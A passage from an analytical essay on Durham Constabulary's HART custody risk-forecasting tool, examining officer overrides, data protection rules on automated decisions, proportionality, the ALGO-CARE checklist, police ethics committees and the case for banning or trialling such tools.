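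With only 11 survey answers, the pilot cannot show how officers generally respond to scores. It provides even less evidence about forecasts, because most of the officers did not routinely use the predictive model or understand how it differed from the harm score. Babuta therefore reached no conclusion on whether the forecasts helped. The thesis does show that blind obedience is not the only risk, since a force can also spend money on a system that its officers don't trust and rarely open.

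### When officer and model disagree

The 2018 report called for a clear procedure for when an officer disagrees with the algorithm. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* suggests what it might include. Officers should be able to override a score, but only because of specific circumstances that the tool does not capture, such as a gang targeting the suspect, and they should write down why. An oversight body should monitor how often officers override the tool, especially how often they lower a score.

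These limits exist because overrides can make a tool's predictions less accurate. The article cites a 2018 study by Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent in which practitioners' overrides seemed to have this effect, with lowered ratings doing worse than raised ones. One likely cause is that the same fact gets counted twice, as when an officer lowers a suspect's rating because of a short criminal record that the model has already taken into account.

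But if only officers who disagreed with the algorithm had to give reasons, it would be easier to agree. Oswald's version is better on this point because she also wants a record of why an officer who disagreed with the algorithm followed it anyway.

Durham was unusually well placed to check whether HART's forecasts influenced its officers' judgements. In the blind exercise, officers had disagreed with HART in about 44% of cases. If they had departed from its forecasts in only 5% of cases once they could see them, the forecasts would clearly have been influencing them, whether or not their judgements improved. Durham does not seem to have published how often officers departed from the forecasts they saw.

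### Automated decisions in data protection law

Data protection law distinguishes between decisions that people make and decisions that machines make. The Data Protection Act 2018 originally barred police from taking significant decisions about people by automated processing alone, unless another law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that bar with a rule that permits such decisions if the force provides safeguards, including a way to contest the decision and have a human review it. The 2025 Act keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health.

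Under the 2025 Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Oswald had already written in 2018 that forces would need evidence of "meaningful" involvement. A custody officer who weighed a HART forecast against other facts would probably meet that test, but one who copied it onto the form might not. The Act makes copying less risky for a force than it was, since offering the safeguards may now be enough, but the older rule against fettering discretion still applies.

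### Choices made before the arrest

All these safeguards apply only once a forecast reaches an officer. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, object that developers have by then settled many of the legal questions. The developers have chosen which records to treat as the truth, what the model will predict, how to test it and what will appear on the screen. Yeung and Harkens argue that these choices engage administrative law, human rights, data protection and equality duties, but that developers usually treat the choices as purely technical.

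HART fits this description well. An officer could disregard its forecast for one suspect, but could not change what it counted as an offence, which errors its builders had chosen to avoid, or how it combined its decision trees' votes into a single risk category.

Yeung and Harkens also describe SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Officials investigated the people it flagged, so humans were involved, but a court still declared the system unlawful. Yeung and Harkens want lawyers to work with developers from the start, and say that criminal justice bodies should not use a tool unless they can show that it complies with the law.

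Oswald had seen part of this problem when she warned that the way a model presents its results could shift the judgement about risk from the officer back to the people who built it. Yeung and Harkens are right that an officer's freedom to overrule a badly designed tool does not fix it, but better design would not make the officer unnecessary. Lawyers could have stopped HART from counting dropped arrests as offences, but they could not have known that a particular suspect had started drug treatment the week before.

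## When police may use an unproven tool, and who should check it

Even if a tool is carefully designed and the officer using it is attentive, the force must still justify using it at all. To forecast what a named person will do, police have to process that person's record, address and other details, which interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The force must therefore show that the interference is proportionate, which roughly means that the benefit is worth the intrusion, but nobody knows how large the benefit of a new tool is.

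### The four questions from Bank Mellat

The usual test of proportionality comes from a 2013 Supreme Court case about Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. The Treasury had told financial institutions not to deal with the bank, and a majority of the judges struck down the order as disproportionate, as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains. A public body defending such a measure has to answer four questions. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? Could the body have used something less intrusive without unacceptably compromising the aim? Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

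Durham could have answered the first two questions about HART before any officer saw a forecast. Preventing serious violence is plainly important enough, and the test on 2013 arrests had shown that the forecasts were informative. Durham could have begun to answer the third by rebuilding the model without postcodes. The fourth was harder to answer because it depended on whether officers would make better decisions with the forecasts than without them.

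Oswald and colleagues proposed "experimental proportionality" to deal with this gap. A public body could use an unproven algorithm for a limited time and under controlled conditions if it reasonably expected a benefit, but would have to justify the tool again once it had results. Oswald and Grace developed the idea into a five-stage model for the health service's smartphone app in *The Covid-19 Contact Tracing App In England and ‘Experimental Proportionality’* (2021). They combined it with continuing oversight in their *Submission to the Independent Review of Administrative Law*. This oversight was necessary because a court reviews only the cases that someone brings, and a suspect who never learns of a forecast is unlikely to sue over it.

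Oswald and colleagues would also bar algorithms from some decisions, such as those that may affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial. This boundary is hard to draw. Durham built HART to pick out people who might kill or seriously injure someone, so a wrong forecast could affect somebody's right to life, yet Oswald and her colleagues did not include HART among the barred uses. In written evidence to Parliament in April 2017, Oswald and Urwin suggested that an algorithm might also help police decide whether to warn someone about a partner's violent past under the scheme known as Clare's Law, where a mistake could lead to a death.

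### What a trial does to the people in it

A suspect can lose a place on Checkpoint because police are trialling a tool, and will not get it back if the tool turns out to be poor. Joh (2025), in *Police Technology Experiments*, argues that the algorithmic surveillance tools American police adopt, and sometimes later abandon, function as experiments on human subjects. A medical researcher testing an unproven treatment would normally need the patient's consent and an ethics committee's approval. Someone in a police cell may feel unable to refuse, so their consent would mean much less.

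However, a force could do much of the testing without affecting anyone. It could require a tool to beat its officers in a blind comparison, like Durham's in 2016, before letting anyone see a forecast. It would then need a live trial only to learn how forecasts change decisions. In that trial, it could limit the harm by letting a forecast bring people into a support scheme but not keep them out.

A live trial may still not show clearly whether a forecast was right, because acting on the forecast can hide what would otherwise have happened. For people who end up in prison, Oswald and Urwin point to an American study of bail that estimated the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. The method works only if the two groups are alike, including in ways the records don't show.

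Police forces also have a poor record of finishing their experiments. In *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues report that UK forces have more often than not abandoned new tools soon after testing them, usually without a formal reason. HART lasted longer, but the full comparison with officers never appeared. A time limit stops a trial from becoming permanent, but if the force doesn't publish what it learned, suspects have been put at risk for little benefit.

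### ALGO-CARE applied to HART

ALGO-CARE, the checklist in the 2018 HART article, lists questions for police forces to answer before and while they use a tool. Oswald and Urwin say the checklist reflects Durham's experience of developing HART, so HART is not an independent test of it.

| Part | What the force has to ask |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep the decision, in practice as well as on paper? |
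| Lawful | Is the intrusion necessary and proportionate, and can the force demonstrate an improvement? |
| Granularity | Is the output detailed enough for its purpose, and is the data sound? |
| Ownership | Who owns the model and the data, and can the force inspect and change them? |
| Challengeable | Who audits the tool, and how do the people it affects learn about it? |
| Accuracy | Can the force justify the errors and check them regularly? |
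| Responsible | Is the tool fair, ethical and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Can the force explain what each factor does, and call on an expert? |

HART did best on Ownership. Durham developed it with university researchers, so the force did not depend on a company's willingness to reveal how it worked. The exception was the Experian data, which Durham bought and later stopped using. In the United States, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing Eric Loomis, although Loomis could not examine how the tool calculated them. Oswald and Urwin doubted that the UK Supreme Court would accept such secrecy. HART also met the Advisory part on paper, though Durham has not shown how often its officers departed from the forecasts.

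The model fitted other parts of the checklist less well. The Granularity part warns against broad-brush grouping, and Experian's household types grouped people that way. Durham published a validation, as the Accuracy part requires, but could not keep updating the model. Barnes could have served as the expert for the Explainable part, but no factor in HART had a fixed effect that he could have stated. Although the force was open about its method, that alone would not have told a particular suspect that a forecast had counted against him.

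A force cannot settle some of ALGO-CARE's questions by filling in a form. Under Lawful, it has to show that the tool will improve on the current system, which is what the trial is supposed to find out. Under Accuracy, it can count the people it wrongly rated high risk, but it must still judge how many such mistakes are acceptable to prevent one serious assault. It also has to judge whether its own tool is fair and in the public interest. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), which praises ALGO-CARE, accepts that no set of metrics can capture the whole range of human values.

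### Who was to check the force

Babuta, Oswald and Rinik wanted to involve people outside the force. The University of Winchester's *Police Use of Machine Learning Algorithms Needs New Regulatory Framework* describes six of the eleven recommendations in their 2018 report. The Home Office would write codes of practice for trials, and an independent evaluation would have to follow each trial before large-scale use. The College of Policing, the professional body for police, would advise forces on how to present a prediction to the person it concerned. The police inspectorate would check whether forces were following the guidance.

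Under RUSI's proposal, local ethics boards of practitioners and academics would examine each planned use of an algorithm. A national working group drawn from policing, computer science, law and ethics would share experience and consider which data to use for training and testing. RUSI did not mention seats on the local boards for residents or people who had been through custody, who would have been more likely to ask how a high rating affects someone's life.

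The strictest proposal was that contracts should require suppliers to make it possible to work out afterwards how the model had produced a prediction and which factors had influenced it, and to provide an expert witness if needed. The authors thought that police should not use a machine-learning model for criminal justice purposes if its predictions could not be reconstructed in this way. It's unclear whether HART would have met this standard. If Durham had kept the model and the suspect's data, it could have rerun the forecast, but that alone would not have shown which details had influenced it.

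Babuta and Oswald's 2020 framework relied less on fixed conditions of this kind. RUSI summarises it as a set of principles and standard processes that would apply to any technology, rather than prescriptive rules for each one. Forces would seek legal, ethical and operational advice from the start, evaluate the algorithm in the setting where officers would use it, and keep checking for discrimination afterwards. According to Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics*, police chiefs and police and crime commissioners would set up a national group to keep a catalogue of every algorithm that forces used to inform operational decisions.

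The catalogue was probably the most useful addition, because nobody can inspect a tool they don't know exists. Flexible processes also stay useful when the technology changes. But a force can complete every stage and still adopt a weak tool, whereas the 2018 condition would have ruled some models out. The framework also proposed calling these tools "classification and prioritisation systems" instead of "predictive policing". The new name describes the mathematics better, though it could make the consequences sound milder than they are.

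### What police and government took up

The National Police Chiefs' Council endorsed the ALGO-CARE checklist in 2018, and nine forces built it into their projects, according to Sheffield Hallam University's *Improving Fairness and Equality in the Use of Police Intelligence Records*. The university wrote that account for a national assessment of research, so it had an interest in showing a large effect. The official listing for Oswald, Grace and colleagues' *ALGOCARE* (2018) does confirm the endorsement, and says a September 2021 review found the checklist still current.

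The proposals for official rules moved more slowly. Beautridge (2020), in a report for the Churchill Fellowship, noted that the guidance RUSI had wanted from the Home Office and the College of Policing had not yet appeared. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* (2021) recommended ALGO-CARE to any force developing a machine-learning algorithm. It divided projects into stages and required test results to be evaluated before deployment, much as Babuta and Oswald had wanted, but forces did not have to follow it. It also recommended that external ethics bodies advise the police but leave the decision to them, and most projects were not expected to need a specialist data ethics committee.

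West Midlands Police already had such a committee, with Oswald as chair and Grace as vice-chair. Oswald reports in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022) that its volunteer members reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. They advised against a model for predicting who would commit the most serious violence, partly because at best 38% of the people it flagged were correctly identified. For HART's high-risk forecasts in 2013, the figure was 33.8%. The comparison is rough, because a rarer offence is harder to predict, but a committee applying the same standard to HART would have had reason to object.

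The committee also delayed a tool that would have used the records of more than 400,000 offenders to profile 8,000 of them. Sheffield Hallam University reports that, after members asked about the age of the data, the force applied its own rules on keeping records, which removed many people from the analysis. This benefited those people before the pilot began.

Oswald suggests that the committee was in effect practising experimental proportionality, but it was doing only the first half. By 2022 its members had not been able to follow a tool into live use, so they could not carry out the later review that the idea depends on. They also had no power to demand information, start an investigation or make the force take their advice. Oswald reports these limits herself, and acknowledges that as chair she could be too close to the committee to judge it.

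Sayer et al. (2025), in *RUDI*, call ALGO-CARE one of the most comprehensive frameworks available, but list a lack of national guidelines among the problems with police algorithms. Since the 2021 guidance already existed, they probably mean guidance with real authority over forces. The Council of Europe had suggested that law might regulate such algorithms better than non-binding ethics and self-regulation, and in 2019 Grace, despite having co-written ALGO-CARE, called this "perhaps an astute observation".

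### Written rules and the courts

In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had given its officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist for live facial recognition and where to use the cameras. The force had explained in its documents that it used the cameras at many kinds of events because it was testing them. The judges found that this account of past use did not limit what the force could do. They added that if an interference with private life is not in accordance with the law, the question of whether it is proportionate does not arise. A force running a trial therefore needs clear written limits before it can rely on the trial's likely benefits.

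The Metropolitan Police did better in 2026, in a case brought by Thompson and Carlo. *AI and Policing*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, explains that the force clarified its facial recognition policy after the claim began. (The post notes that barristers from 11KBW acted for the force.) The new version set out why, where and for whom officers could use the technology, and told them how to consider proportionality. The claimants argued that parts of it could justify using the cameras in more than half of London. The court replied that a broad power can be lawful if there are principles to prevent its arbitrary use. It did not decide whether facial recognition was itself proportionate.

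If judges took the same approach to a tool like HART, a force would probably have to write down whom it could assess, which decisions a forecast could inform and how officers should use it, but it might not need a new Act of Parliament. That would help supporters of supervised trials, but it would also let the police write many of the rules themselves.

### A ban or a supervised trial

Fair Trials wants the law to prohibit tools like HART. It objects that the model was designed to overestimate people's risk of reoffending and used racist profiles, and that the public did not know how many people it had assessed. These criticisms are well founded, given how Durham built and used the tool.

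The case for a ban does not depend on HART's particular faults, because a more accurate model would still learn from uneven arrest records, which neither an ethics board nor an expert witness can correct. A ban would also protect people who never find out that a forecast was made about them, whereas safeguards require someone to notice each mistake and have the authority to act on it.

Supporters of trials can reply that custody officers will keep judging who is dangerous whether or not a model advises them. Officers use many of the same records, and in Durham's preliminary figures they were right slightly less often than HART. A ban would remove one way of measuring officers' judgements. It could also stop police from testing a tool that would get more people into support and keep them out of court. Oswald and colleagues accept a ban for the most serious decisions, so they differ from Fair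 Trials mainly over how widely it should apply.

The argument for trials is much stronger when a forecast can only bring someone extra help than when it can take away their chance to avoid prosecution. It also depends on having a supervisor who can stop a trial that is going badly. The West Midlands committee could not do that, and neither could anyone relying on ALGO-CARE alone. Until a regulator or other outside body has that power, Fair Trials has the stronger argument about tools whose forecasts can count against a suspect, as HART's did.

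The government has decided to use AI much more widely in policing. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported in June that ministers were preparing a national hub to sort evidence, transcribe recordings and analyse case files for forces across England and Wales, which could free up 3,000 officers for frontline work. None of those tasks involves forecasting whether a suspect will offend, but a flaw in a national tool could affect far more people than HART did. A hub meant to speed up police work would also be an awkward choice to decide when a tool should be switched off.
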